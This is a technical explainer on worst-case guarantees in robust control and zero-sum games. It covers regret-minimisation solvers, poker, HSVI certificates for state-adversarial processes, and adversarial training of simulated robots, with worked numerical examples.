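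| Gain | Cost if nature never pushes | Worst-case cost at g² = 4 | Threshold for g² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.618 | 1.618 | 1.921 | 3.62 |
| 0.758 | 1.673 | 1.758 | 2.74 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The robust controller for g² = 4 performs about 3% worse than the ordinary one when nothing goes wrong, but about 8% better in the worst case.

Errors in the model can be treated as pushes. If the true system is x′ = (1 + δ)x + u, the error has the same effect as a push w = δx, and the guarantee becomes Σ(x² + u²) ≤ 1.758x₀² + 4δ²Σx². The total cost is finite as long as |δ| stays within a fixed limit below 1/2, even if δ changes from step to step.

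*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) treats a robot's extra weight as an adversary pushing against it. The paper defines two games in which the adversary interferes with the agent's action. In the first, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α at each step. The agent has a deterministic robust-optimal policy in this game because each step carries out only one player's action. This game is a special case of a robust decision process with a rectangular set.

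In the second game, the system carries out a weighted average of the two actions, and the agent may have to randomise. Suppose both players choose numbers between −1 and 1, the system carries out the plain average, and the reward is the size of the result. If the agent's action is predictable, the adversary can choose its opposite and reduce the reward to 0. Choosing 1 or −1 by a coin toss guarantees an expected reward of 1/2. The vehicle does not need to randomise because its cost penalises large values of x, whereas the reward here grows with the size of the result.

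### Two players and an uncertain model

In a distributionally robust Markov game, several players interact and none knows the model exactly. In *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (Roch and Wang, 2026), each player prepares for the model that is worst for that player. Two players with opposed rewards may then prepare for different models, so the payoffs they plan for need not sum to zero, and the zero-sum proof no longer applies.

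Roch and Wang give a two-player example that they say has no equilibrium in stationary strategies. Each player picks option 1 or 2, and the process then moves for good to state G, where player 1 earns 1 per step from player 2, or to state B, where nobody earns anything. Different picks lead to B. In the first model, matching on 1 always leads to G and matching on 2 leads there with probability ε. The second model swaps these probabilities. If the players choose option 1 with probabilities p and q, player 1's worst-case average reward is

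U = min[pq + ε(1 − p)(1 − q), εpq + (1 − p)(1 − q)].

Suppose ε = 1/2. The most player 1 can guarantee is 1/4, by tossing a fair coin, but player 2 can't hold U below 1/3. The gap arises because nature and player 2 act as a team against player 1 without a shared coin. If one coin toss chose both player 2's option and the model that gives player 1 less for that option, the team could hold player 1 to 1/4.

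The proof gives player 2 the payoff −U, so nature always chooses the model that favors player 2. This conflicts with the paper's definition, in which each player's payoff is evaluated under the model that is worst for that player. Under that definition, both players tossing fair coins is an equilibrium. Against a fair coin, player 1 reaches G with probability ½[p + ε(1 − p)] in one model and ½[εp + (1 − p)] in the other, and the smaller of the two is highest at p = 1/2. Player 2 minimizes the larger of the two matching expressions in q by choosing q = 1/2. The example therefore lacks a stationary equilibrium only if nature favors one player. The example also links the probabilities for two pairs of actions in the same state, although the paper otherwise assumes (s,a)-rectangular sets. Roch and Wang's main theorems show that stationary equilibria exist under extra conditions, for example if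 the ambiguity set is convex and compact and play keeps returning to every state whatever the players and nature do.

### When nature isn't malicious

Critics of worst-case design object that it is too pessimistic, since no opponent chooses the machine's survival rates to hurt the engineer. The robust policy runs the machine slowly because of a single bad case, a survival probability of 0.6, and gives up a return of up to 10.5 if the true probability is 0.9.

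One reply is to make the ambiguity set smaller and base it on data. If the true model lies in the set, the policy earns at least its guarantee. As Grand-Clément points out, a set with a 95% chance of containing the true model therefore gives a guarantee that holds with at least 95% probability. Suppose the engineer estimates the survival probability at fast speed as 0.75. By the normal approximation, the 95% confidence interval is 0.6 to 0.9 after about 32 trials. After 288 trials with the same average, it would narrow to 0.7 to 0.8. Running fast would then guarantee 5.41, more than the 5.26 from running slowly, so the robust policy would switch to running fast.

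This is harder with many unknowns. If a process has 100 independently estimated probabilities, each with a 95% interval, the chance that all the intervals are correct is only about 0.6%. Raising that chance to 95% requires intervals about 1.8 times as wide. A rectangular set then lets nature choose the worst end of all 100. It's very unlikely that every estimate is wrong in the harmful direction, and coupled sets can exclude such cases. One kind, nicknamed "lightning does not strike twice", limits how many states can depart from their estimates. The smaller set makes the computation harder and may require a controller with memory.

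Another reply is to have the agent guard against high regret instead of low return. A policy's regret in a given model is the difference between its return and the best return possible in that model. A minimax-regret policy minimizes the largest regret across the possible models. With the original ranges, the largest regret is 10.53 − 5.26 = 5.26 for running slowly and 6.90 − 4.35 = 2.55 for running fast. Of the two speeds, fast is therefore the minimax-regret choice, while slow is the maximin choice.

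Minimax regret is itself a maximin problem, so the equivalence carries over to it. In the T/B game, the best payoff is 1 under model l and 2 under model r. Subtracting these from the columns gives a new zero-sum game in which the payoffs are regrets with a minus sign:

| | l | r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T | 0 | −2 |
| B | −3 | 0 |

The robust-optimal strategy here plays T with probability 3/5, which limits expected regret to 1.2, whereas the 4/5 mixture can have an expected regret of 1.6. Nature's equilibrium mixture still puts 2/5 on l, because subtracting a number from a whole column doesn't affect the comparison between T and B. The maximin and minimax-regret policies are therefore best responses to the same belief about the model, but their results differ when that belief is wrong. In the original payoffs, the 3/5 mixture guarantees an expected payoff of only −0.2, so it would be a poor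 choice for a system that must never average a loss.

In a sequential problem, regret also tends to be harder to compute. The best return for someone who knows the model depends on all the transition probabilities together, so nature can no longer minimise separately in each state, even if the ambiguity set is rectangular.

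## Computed solutions and the guarantees they certify

When a control problem is written as a zero-sum game, an equilibrium solver returns a strategy for each player. Even if neither strategy is exactly optimal, the two together limit how far the robust policy's worst-case performance can fall short of the best possible.

Suppose a solver for the T/B game stops with a row strategy that picks T with probability 0.78 and a column strategy that picks l with probability 0.42. The row strategy earns 3 × 0.78 − 2 = 0.34 against l and 2 × 0.22 = 0.44 against r, so it guarantees 0.34. Against the column strategy, T earns 0.42 and B earns 2 − 4 × 0.42 = 0.32, so no row strategy can earn more than 0.42. The best guarantee therefore lies between 0.34 and 0.42, so even without knowing the value of the game, the engineer can tell that the row strategy falls short of it by at most 0.08. (The true shortfall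 is 0.06.)

A guarantee and a cap together form a certificate. Checking one takes a single best-response calculation for each player, however the solver found the strategies. The size of the gap depends on both strategies. If the column strategy had picked l with probability 0.6, the cap would have been 0.6, and the gap for the same row strategy would have been 0.26. A large gap can therefore come from a poor policy or from a poor strategy for the opponent.

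### Linear programming and the sequence form

A linear program maximises or minimises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. The row player of the T/B game wants the probability p of playing T that gives the highest guarantee v:

maximise v subject to 3p − 2 ≥ v and 2 − 2p ≥ v, with p between 0 and 1.

The column player wants the probability q of playing l that gives the lowest cap w:

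minimise w subject to q ≤ w and 2 − 4q ≤ w, with q between 0 and 1.

These two programs are duals of each other, so their optimal values are equal by the duality theorem of linear programming. Here both are 0.4, at p = 4/5 and q = 2/5. The same method solves any finite table in time polynomial in its size.

The sequence form replaces the table of complete plans, which is too big to write down for a sequential game. In the two-round T/B game, the row player has 32 plans but only five decisions with two options each, so a strategy in sequence form is a list of ten numbers, one for each option. Each number is the product of the probabilities of the player's own choices up to and including that option. The numbers for opening with T and with B add up to 1. If the row player opens with T and the column player with l, the two numbers for the row player's next choice add up to the number for opening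 with T. Similar equations hold after the other three openings.

The expected payoff is then a sum over all the ways the game can end. Each term is the product of one number from the row player's list, one from the column player's, the probability of the chance events and the payoff. The sum is linear in each player's list, so linear programming works again, and the size of the program grows in proportion to the game tree. For ten rounds, each player needs about 700,000 numbers, whereas the number of plans has more than 100,000 digits. Dividing each number by the one before it gives the behavioural strategy, as in Kuhn's formula. The method needs perfect recall for the same reason the formula does. Carminati and colleagues trace the method to Romanovskii, and von Stengel later rediscovered it.

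### Regret and the average strategy

Large games need too much memory even in sequence form, so many solvers let two simulated players play the game over and over and learn from the results. Suppose they play n rounds, using strategies xₜ and yₜ in round t. A player's regret is how much more the best single strategy would have earned against the strategies the opponent used:

R₁ = max over x of Σₜ u(x, yₜ) − Σₜ u(xₜ, yₜ),
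R₂ = Σₜ u(xₜ, yₜ) − min over y of Σₜ u(xₜ, y).

When we add the two, the payoffs that the players actually received cancel. Let x̄ and ȳ be the averages of the strategies over the n rounds. Since the payoff is linear in each player's strategy, Σₜ u(x, yₜ) is n times u(x, ȳ), and Σₜ u(xₜ, y) is n times u(x̄, y). So

R₁ + R₂ = n × [max over x of u(x, ȳ) − min over y of u(x̄, y)] = n × [c(ȳ) − g(x̄)].

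The equilibrium gap of the average strategies is exactly the total regret divided by n, the number of rounds, however the players chose their strategies. The average strategies therefore approach equilibrium under any learning rule whose regret grows more slowly than n, and the regret so far shows how close they are.

Regret matching is the simplest rule in common use. Each player keeps a running total of the regret for every action and plays the actions with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals. In the T/B game, suppose both players choose their first action by tossing a coin. The expected payoff is 0.25. T would have earned 0.5 and B nothing, so the row player has a regret of 0.25 for T and plays T next. The column player could have held the payoff to −0.5 with l, so it has a regret of 0.75 for l and plays l next. After the second round, the highest totals are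 still 0.25 and 0.75, so the gap is (0.25 + 0.75)/2 = 1/2.

| Round | Probability of T | Probability of l | Gap of this round's strategies | Gap of the averages so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 3.53 | 0.37 |

*Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) gives the standard bound on regret matching, which is that regret after n rounds is at most the range of payoffs times √(number of actions) times √n. In the T/B game this is 4√2 × √n for each player, so the gap is at most 11.3/√n, and the bound guarantees a gap of 0.01 only from round 1,280,000. *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (2025) notes that these methods often do much better in practice. Many of them give later rounds more weight in the average,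 which helps because early strategies tend to be bad.

### Why the latest strategy may be worse

By round 8 the average strategies are closer to equilibrium than at the start, but the latest strategies are much further away. The column player has been playing r for several rounds, so the row player has built up regret for B and is switching to it. In round 9 the row player plays B with certainty, which guarantees only −2. The column player will then react. Low regret limits what the players have lost over the whole run, and strategies that keep swinging back and forth can meet that limit.

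This matters in practice because the program already has the latest strategy, while the average takes extra storage and, in a sequential game, must weight each strategy by how likely it is to reach each decision. *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret-Matching Algorithms in Games* (2023) found that the latest strategies of many practical variants of regret matching might not converge, even in a game with a three-by-three payoff table. The latest strategies of other variants do converge, and the paper proved a fast rate for versions of these that restart from time to time. For game trees, *Last-iterate Convergence in Extensive-Form Games* (2021) proved that the latest strategy does converge under optimistic mirror descent, a different family of methods.

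*Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026) gives the first proof that the latest strategies of one regret matching variant converge to a single equilibrium on every zero-sum table without restarts. The equilibrium gap eventually shrinks by a constant factor per round. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) reports that the latest strategies can converge much faster than the averages on benchmark games. Yet for predictive regret matching⁺, a prominent variant, researchers had no general guarantee even for the averages.

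An engineer can still use such a method without proving in advance that it will converge, because a small computed gap shows that the solver has succeeded on the game in question. The latest strategy is as good as an average strategy with the same gap.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Zinkevich and colleagues introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) in 2007 to apply this idea to game trees. CFR runs a separate copy of regret matching at each information set. It calculates how much better each option there would have done than the player's current strategy, and multiplies the difference by the probability that chance and the opponent bring play to that information set. It leaves out the probability that the player's own choices lead there, so the player also learns at decisions that its current strategy avoids.

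In the dial game, suppose the adversary always reports the next position, and the agent tosses a coin to choose between the reported position and the one before it. The report "1" then arrives with probability 1/3, always from position 3. Answering "3" would earn 1 instead of the coin toss's average of 1/2, so the regret for that answer is 1/3 × (1 − 1/2) = 1/6. The other two reports each give the same regret. The three regrets sum to 1/2, which is what the agent would gain by always answering with the position before the report.

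When decisions follow one another, the sum is an upper bound on the player's total regret. If the regret at each information set grows like √n, so does the total, and the identity above shows that the gap of the average strategies goes to zero. The step from local to total regret fails for forgetful players. Each round takes time proportional to the size of the tree, and the solver doesn't need to store a linear program.

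A variant called CFR-BR makes the opponent play a best response in every round. *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (2019) describes the convergence of its averages, but the best responses also imply a bound for individual strategies. Against a best response, the row player earns exactly g(xₜ) in round t. A robust-optimal strategy would have earned at least v in every round, so the row player's n payoffs add up to at least nv − R₁. The average of the guarantees g(xₜ) is therefore at least v − R₁/n, and at least one of the strategies has a guarantee that high. The drawback is that every round requires a full best-response calculation.

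### Building a strategy out of best responses

Two older methods use only best responses. In fictitious play, each player's next strategy is a best response to the average of the opponent's past strategies. In each round of the T/B game, the row player plays either pure T or pure B, except at ties, but the average of these strategies approaches the 4/5 mixture. The gap of the averages goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

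Double oracle starts with a small table of a few strategies for each player. It solves that table, finds each player's best response in the full game to the other's solution, adds these responses to the table and repeats. In the three-by-three table from the proof that the two sets of policies are the same, the payoffs against l, m and r are 1, 1 and 3 for T; 1, 1 and 2 for M; and 0, −1 and 4 for B. Suppose the small table contains only M and r.

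1. The row player's best response to r is B, which earns 4. The column player's best response to M is l, which holds it to 1. The gap is 3.
2. After adding B and l, the small table has the equilibrium M against l, with payoff 1. Nothing in the full table earns more than 1 against l or holds M below 1. The gap is 0, so the method stops.

It never had to add T or m. It also returned M, although T dominates it.

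In a finite game, double oracle must stop because it eventually runs out of new strategies to add. The two best responses in each step also provide a certificate without extra computation. But Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that both methods can need very many rounds. CFR generally converges faster.

### Worst-case losses in poker and other large games

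Poker was the main test of these solvers for years. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2015), Bowling, Burch and colleagues used a faster form of CFR on two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet. The resulting strategy loses an average of about 0.001 big blinds a hand to its worst-case opponent, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. A player who always folds loses an average of 0.75 big blinds a hand, because folding loses half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other. The 0.001 is a true worst case because the researchers computed a best response over the whole game rather than relying on matches against strong players.

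No-limit hold'em, in which players choose their own bet sizes, is too large for that calculation, so programs instead solve a limited part of the game from the current position while the hand is being played. *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) runs a round of CFR in 47 to 54 milliseconds on a desktop machine, which allows hundreds of rounds in a few seconds. Given the same time, its strategy is about one seventh as exploitable as that of another efficient solver. That ratio doesn't bound how much either strategy could lose over a whole game.

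Solving one part of a game at a time can also make a good strategy worse. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) started from near-equilibrium strategies for rock-paper-scissors and a version of matching pennies, with exploitability below 0.02, and re-solved part of each game. One method assumes that the opponent has kept to the original strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, it can settle on a mixture of scissors and paper, which an opponent can exploit by playing scissors. Training a controller against a fixed equilibrium adversary has the same problem. A second method protects against this by giving the opponent an extra choice. The exploitability of the resulting strategy rose at first and then settled slightly above that of the original.

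When researchers cannot compute a strategy's worst case, they often report match results instead. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) played several re-solving methods against one another and recorded how each did against its toughest opponent in the group. The paper calls this "a very limited approximation of exploitability". A strategy can beat every opponent in the group and still lose heavily to one outside it.

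Rudolph and colleagues released software that computes the exact exploitability of any pair of strategies in five games with between 6 and 27 million information sets, in roughly 30 to 90 seconds. Four are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex (a board game about connecting opposite edges) in which players can't see each other's moves, and the fifth is a form of liar's dice. The computed values have margins below 0.0003. In one three-by-three version of Hex, the value is 1, so the first player can force a win without seeing where the opponent has played. In phantom tic-tac-toe, the value is 0.667.

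### When the opponent sees everything

In robust control, the opponent often knows more than the agent. A one-sided partially observable stochastic game describes the extreme case, in which the agent can't see the state and the opponent sees everything except the action the agent is about to take. Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček adapted heuristic search value iteration (HSVI) to these games in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, with security problems in mind.

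HSVI is an algorithm for finding the value V(b) of the game at a starting belief b, which gives the probability of each state. For a fixed agent policy, the opponent sees the starting state and can choose the worst reply for each one. The policy's guarantee at b is therefore the average of its guarantees from the individual states, weighted by b. In the three-state process with γ = 0.99, "always a₁" guarantees 100b₂ + 100b₃ and "a₂ once, then always a₁" guarantees 100b₁ + 99b₂. At the belief (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), these equal 40 and 79.8, so the value there is at least 79.8. HSVI stores many such linear functions, and its lower bound at any belief is the largest of their values there.

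V is convex because it is the upper envelope of a collection of linear functions, and the upper bound uses this. If HSVI has upper bounds on V at two beliefs, then between those beliefs V lies on or below the straight line joining the bounds. HSVI starts with the same upper bound at every belief, the return from earning the highest reward forever, which is 100 here.

Each exploration begins at the starting belief and repeats these steps:

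1. Solve two small games for the current step by linear programming, one with later values from the lower bound and one with later values from the upper bound. *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2019) calls these stage games.
2. Use the solutions to raise the lower bound and reduce the upper bound at the current belief.
3. Among the possible pairs of an action and an observation, find the one that contributes most to the remaining uncertainty, counting both its probability and how far the two bounds at the next belief exceed the gap allowed there. Move to that belief.

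The allowed gap grows with depth, because discounting makes later errors matter less. Once no branch has a gap above this limit, HSVI goes back up the path and updates the bounds again. It repeats the exploration until the bounds at the starting belief differ by at most ε.

Every linear function in the lower bound comes from a policy the agent can follow, so the agent gets a policy that guarantees at least the lower bound. The opponent likewise gets a strategy that caps the return at the upper bound. The two bounds are the same kind of certificate as 0.34 and 0.42 in the T/B game. *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to games in which neither player sees the state.

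### Solving state-adversarial decision processes

In an SA-MDP, the adversary knows the true state and the agent's whole record, so the game is one-sided. HSVI for one-sided games assumes that both players move at once, but here the agent acts after it receives the adversary's report. Kaplowitz and colleagues therefore split each step in two. The adversary first picks a report from B(s) while the agent has only a dummy action, and then the agent picks a real action while the adversary has only a dummy action.

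The new game has twice as many steps, so it replaces the discount factor γ with √γ to keep the overall discounting the same. Each reward arrives one half-step late, so the new game also divides it by √γ. With γ = 0.81, for example, the delay multiplies the first reward by 0.9, and dividing by 0.9 cancels this. Strategies in the two games correspond one to one and earn the same returns, so an ε-equilibrium of one corresponds to an ε-equilibrium of the other.

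HSVI provably still works, and always stops, when the permitted actions depend on the state in this way. The proof's worst-case bound on the effort is very loose when γ is near 1. The bound relies on treating beliefs within a distance D as neighbours, and for γ = 0.999, ε = 0.01 and rewards that span a range of 1, D has to be below about 2.5 billionths. The solver did far better than this bound on the two-stage process with a known value of 0, and on random game trees with four actions at each decision.

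| Depth | States | Time | Explorations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 23 | under 0.01 s | 6 |
| 4 | 743 | 0.08 s | 28 |
| 6 | 12,263 | 1.48 s | 257 |
| 8 | 196,583 | 52.49 s | 2,564 |
| 10 | 3.1 million | 2,200 s | 18,000 |

The first four rows are averages over five random games. The last row is a separate result from one processor core of a laptop, with 8.6 gigabytes of memory. Kaplowitz and colleagues say the time grows by a factor of 20 to 30 for every two extra steps, but their times grow by factors of about 18, 35 and 42, so the growth seems to be speeding up. At a factor of 42, depth 12 would take about a day.

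The discount factor is also uncertain, because the main text gives it as 0.999 and the appendix on run times gives it as 0.99. HSVI can't handle undiscounted problems, so both values approximate no discounting. But a reward ten steps away keeps 99% of its weight with a factor of 0.999 and only 90% with 0.99.

### Twelve decisions of Freeway

The largest realistic test is Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Kaplowitz and colleagues listed every state the game could reach in 12 decisions, with each action lasting 30 frames, and merged states that behave alike. This left 5,242 groups of histories, and the solver took 2.07 seconds. The random trees of depth 8 had 87,375 groups.

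From the ordinary starting screen, the agent had an optimal sequence of moves that didn't depend on what it saw, so false observations couldn't make it do worse. The test therefore starts from one of two states, chosen with equal probability and taken from different moments of play. Their screens are similar enough that the adversary is allowed to report one as the other.

| Setting | Agent's return | Bounds |
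| --- | --- | --- |
| No adversary | 0.857 | |
| Agent and adversary with full memory | 0.817 | 0.816584 to 0.816861 |
| Agent and adversary without memory | 0.759 (approximate) | none given |

The bounds in the middle row show that, within this model and apart from rounding errors in the linear programs, the agent's policy earns at least 0.816584 against any adversary that makes only permitted reports. No policy can guarantee more than 0.816861. By the paper's figures, the adversary's false reports therefore reduce what the best-prepared agent earns by about 0.04. The guarantee doesn't cover starting screens other than the two in the model, more than twelve decisions, or larger changes to the image.

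Kaplowitz and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that memory helps the agent here, because the agent can use it to detect manipulation. Memory can't lower the best guarantee, since an agent can always ignore what it remembers. But the 0.759 has no bounds, so the difference of 0.058 is only an estimate of how much memory helps. A better memoryless policy might exist, and the policy behind the figure might guarantee less than 0.759, as happened with the listed memoryless policy in the two-stage process. Finding that policy's true guarantee in Freeway would take one pass through the game from the last decision to the first.

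## Experiments with trained agents and adversaries

The Freeway solver could certify its policy because it listed every state the game could reach in twelve decisions. A simulated robot has continuous joint angles, speeds and forces, so nobody can list its states. Researchers instead use deep reinforcement learning, in which the agent and the adversary are neural networks. Training adjusts each network's weights in small steps along the gradient, the direction that seems to improve that player's return fastest. If training reached an equilibrium, the agent's policy would be robust-optimal. To test the trained agent's robustness, researchers usually fix its policy and train a new adversary to attack it.

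### What a learned attacker can establish

If the agent uses policy x and the attacker has learned strategy y, the agent's return under attack is u(x, y). This is only an upper bound on the worst-case return g(x), which can be much lower, so surviving a learned attacker doesn't guarantee a good worst-case return.

If the row player in the T/B game tosses a fair coin, it guarantees only −0.5, because the column player can choose l. But if the attacker's training gets stuck on r, the coin toss earns 1 and the robust-optimal mixture earns only 0.4, so the test ranks the two policies in the wrong order. Training several attackers and keeping the lowest return gives a better upper bound on the worst-case return, but the bound is exact only if one of the attackers is a best response.

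A successful attack is much more informative. If the attacker does find l, the coin-tosser's guarantee is certainly no better than −0.5.

The same problem affects estimates of the equilibrium gap, which an engineer can make by training a new attacker against the agent and a new agent against the adversary. If either learned response falls short of a true best response, the estimate is smaller than the real gap.

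### Forces on simulated robots

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to control five simulated machines while an adversary pushed them. The adversary could push a pendulum and a swimming robot at their centres, a one-legged hopper on its foot, a two-legged walker on both feet, and a running "half-cheetah" on its torso and both feet. Both players saw the true state, and the adversary's reward was the negative of the agent's. Pinto and colleagues wanted to model errors in friction or mass as extra forces, as H-infinity control does.

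They cite the equivalence of minimax and Nash equilibria for such games but don't solve for an equilibrium. Instead, they train the agent for a while against a fixed adversary, then train the adversary against the fixed agent, and repeat. They ran 100 rounds for the pendulum and 500 for the other machines, and trained 50 policies per task from different random starts.

The best policies earned the following average rewards when nothing pushed the machines:

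| Machine | Ordinary training | Training with an adversary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker | 5,418 | 5,854 |

Robustness alone can't explain the results for the half-cheetah and the walker. Without disturbances, no policy can beat an optimal ordinary policy, and both methods used networks of the same size. Ordinary training must therefore have failed to find the best policy its network could represent. The adversary may have helped by leading the agent into situations from which it could learn more.

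Pinto and colleagues also trained a new adversary against each finished policy. The policies that had trained with an adversary did better in this test, and they generally coped better with changes in mass and friction. But the new adversary had the same kind of powers as the one in training, and the researchers tested chosen values of mass and friction instead of searching for the worst case. The results are good evidence that the method improves robustness to these changes, but not a guarantee.

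An equilibrium probably exists in these games, but it's less clear that alternating training can find it. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) relies on a theorem for finitely many states and actions, which doesn't cover continuous forces. But Tessler and colleagues cite a 1970 extension by Maitra and Parthasarathy to compact action sets, under suitable continuity conditions.

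### Training that goes round in circles

Alternating training can fail in the T/B game. If each player trains until it has a best response to the other, the agent keeps switching between T and B as the adversary switches between l and r. Whenever training stops, the agent is left with either T, which guarantees 0, or B, which guarantees −2.

Smaller steps don't solve the problem. With p for the probability of T and q for the probability of l, the expected payoff is

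u = 5pq − 2p − 4q + 2.

The row player moves p along the gradient 5q − 2, and the column player moves q against the gradient 5p − 4. Both gradients are zero at the equilibrium, p = 4/5 and q = 2/5. If the players start nearby and take turns updating, they circle the equilibrium at a roughly constant distance. If they update simultaneously with a step size of 0.01, they spiral outwards, and the distance doubles about every 555 steps until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1.

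Deep reinforcement learning adds sampling noise and errors in the networks' estimates. *UACER* (2025) attributes the instability and poor convergence of adversarial training to the players' concurrent updates and the adversary's disturbances. It trains several critics, networks that estimate future return, and takes their uncertainty into account. Training two players also requires more computation. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) notes that earlier methods for handling falsified observations, which trained the agent and the adversary alternately, needed twice as many training steps.

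### An adversary that interferes with actions

Tessler and colleagues had a convergence proof for one of their two games, the one in which the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α. Their exact algorithm computes the agent's best policy against the current adversary, then moves the adversary a fraction η of the way towards a more damaging policy. Each iteration multiplies the error in the value by at most

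1 − η + γη.

With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, this factor is 0.999, so halving the error takes at most about 693 iterations.

The version for robots replaces the exact computations with neural networks, and Tessler and colleagues call it a heuristic because the proof no longer applies. Training usually alternates several gradient steps for the agent with one for the adversary. Both networks are deterministic, which is a limitation in the second game, where the two players' actions are averaged, because the best policy there may have to randomise.

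How much this restriction lowers the guarantee depends on α, the adversary's weight. In the earlier example, where the reward is the absolute value of the plain average of two numbers between −1 and 1, randomising raises the guarantee from 0 to 1/2. If the adversary's weight is 0.1, always choosing 1 guarantees 0.8, while choosing 1 or −1 by a coin toss guarantees 0.9. Tessler and colleagues used weights between 0.01 and 0.2 in their robot experiments, so the restriction may have lowered the guarantee only slightly, but they didn't train randomised policies for comparison.

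They tuned the method on the hopper and then tested it on other robots, changing the robots' masses or replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones. In most domains, both games produced policies that outperformed those from ordinary training, with or without these changes. The tests didn't include a learned attacker, and random actions are a weak substitute for one because they rarely do the most damage when the robot is most vulnerable.

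The method also failed on the pendulum, where the policy from the replacement game did worse than the ordinary one. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings chosen for the hopper may not suit the pendulum, or that the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn the task. If the adversary was too strong, training against a weaker one might give the agent a better guarantee against the strong one.

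One experiment tested the theory more directly. In the replacement game, max-min equals min-max even for deterministic policies, so it shouldn't matter whether the agent or the adversary gets more updates if training converges. But giving the adversary more updates made the agent perform worse. Tessler and colleagues suggest that this happened either because the agent had fewer updates, as the total number of steps was the same, or because the stronger adversary drove it more quickly to a poor solution. A run with more adversary updates and the same number of agent updates would help separate these explanations. Either way, the result suggests that training was incomplete, because the theorem rules out a difference between the exact solutions.

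### Disturbances that can't jump

A gust of wind that blows hard from the left is unlikely to blow hard from the right a fraction of a second later. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, therefore gave the adversary two limits. If pₜ is the disturbance at step t, then

‖pₜ‖ ≤ ε and ‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖ ≤ ε̄.

ε limits the size of the disturbance, and ε̄ limits how much it can change in one step. The experiments usually use ε̄ = ε/5, so in one dimension with ε = 1, an adversary needs ten steps to move the disturbance from −1 to 1. The adversary could alter the agent's observations, its actions, or both.

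GRAD adapts double oracle to neural networks. It estimates the payoffs in the table from play and approximates each best response by training a new network against the equilibrium mixture of its opponents so far. Keeping the old opponents should reduce the cycling that occurs when agent and adversary are trained in alternation, because a new agent that forgets how to handle earlier attacks will lose to some of the mixture. The agents also have a memory, which matters when observations may be false.

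To test an agent, Liang and colleagues trained adversaries against it from scratch. They trained ten agents with each method and reported the one with the median performance under attack. When the adversary falsified observations and had to change its disturbances gradually, GRAD received 45% more reward on average than the best competing method. When the adversary altered the actions of a simulated humanoid, GRAD's lead was 40% if the disturbances had to change gradually and 17% if they did not.

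They also tested an attacker that applied the limit on changes to its average disturbance over the past ten steps:

| Robot | Best rival's reward | GRAD's reward | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 2,334 | 2,869 | 23% |
| Walker | 2,619 | 3,134 | 20% |
| Half-cheetah | 4,228 | 4,439 | 5% |
| Ant | 3,229 | 3,617 | 12% |
| Humanoid | 2,017 | 2,736 | 36% |

For the half-cheetah, the difference is smaller than the standard deviation of either method's reward. GRAD also trained for longer, with 10 million steps on the three simpler robots and 20 million on the ant and the humanoid, whereas the competing methods that used alternating training had 2 million or 10 million, depending on the task. Some of GRAD's advantage may come from the extra training instead of the equilibrium method.

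### Evidence that the test attackers were too weak

The limit on changes only takes options away from the adversary. Against a fixed agent, a perfect attacker without the limit therefore does at least as much damage as a perfect attacker with it. Once ε̄ reaches 2ε, the limit has no effect, because no two permitted disturbances are more than 2ε apart.

Liang and colleagues found the opposite when they attacked WocaR-PPO, a rival method that estimates the worst case without training an adversary. The attack worked well with the limit at ε̄ = 0.02, but the agent's reward rose as they relaxed the limit. The less restricted attackers could have used the same disturbances but didn't find them. Liang and colleagues explain that the limit helps the attacker by narrowing its search. The reward under the unrestricted attack therefore overstated the agent's worst-case return.

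Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD reaches an approximate equilibrium if play has a finite horizon and the actions are discrete, because GRAD, like double oracle, then runs out of new policies to add. The proof doesn't cover the robots, because their actions are continuous.

Even in the finite case, the proof assumes that every learned response comes within ε/4 of a true best response (here ε is the permitted equilibrium gap, not the size of a disturbance). The errors in the two responses can then make the measured gap at most ε/2 smaller than the true gap, so a measured gap below ε/2 means a true gap below ε. Without a bound on the quality of the learned responses, a small measured gap doesn't guarantee a small true gap. The attackers that did less damage when they had more options show that such a bound can't simply be assumed.

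An agent can also face changes that its training didn't model. In another test, Liang and colleagues altered the robots' physical parameters. Limiting an actuator in the half-cheetah's back cut GRAD's average reward by 77%, from 6,047 to 1,369. The two rival methods fell to 1,143 and 768, so GRAD still scored highest. A guarantee against false observations or altered actions wouldn't have ruled out this loss, because a weaker actuator may have effects that no disturbance covered by the guarantee can reproduce.

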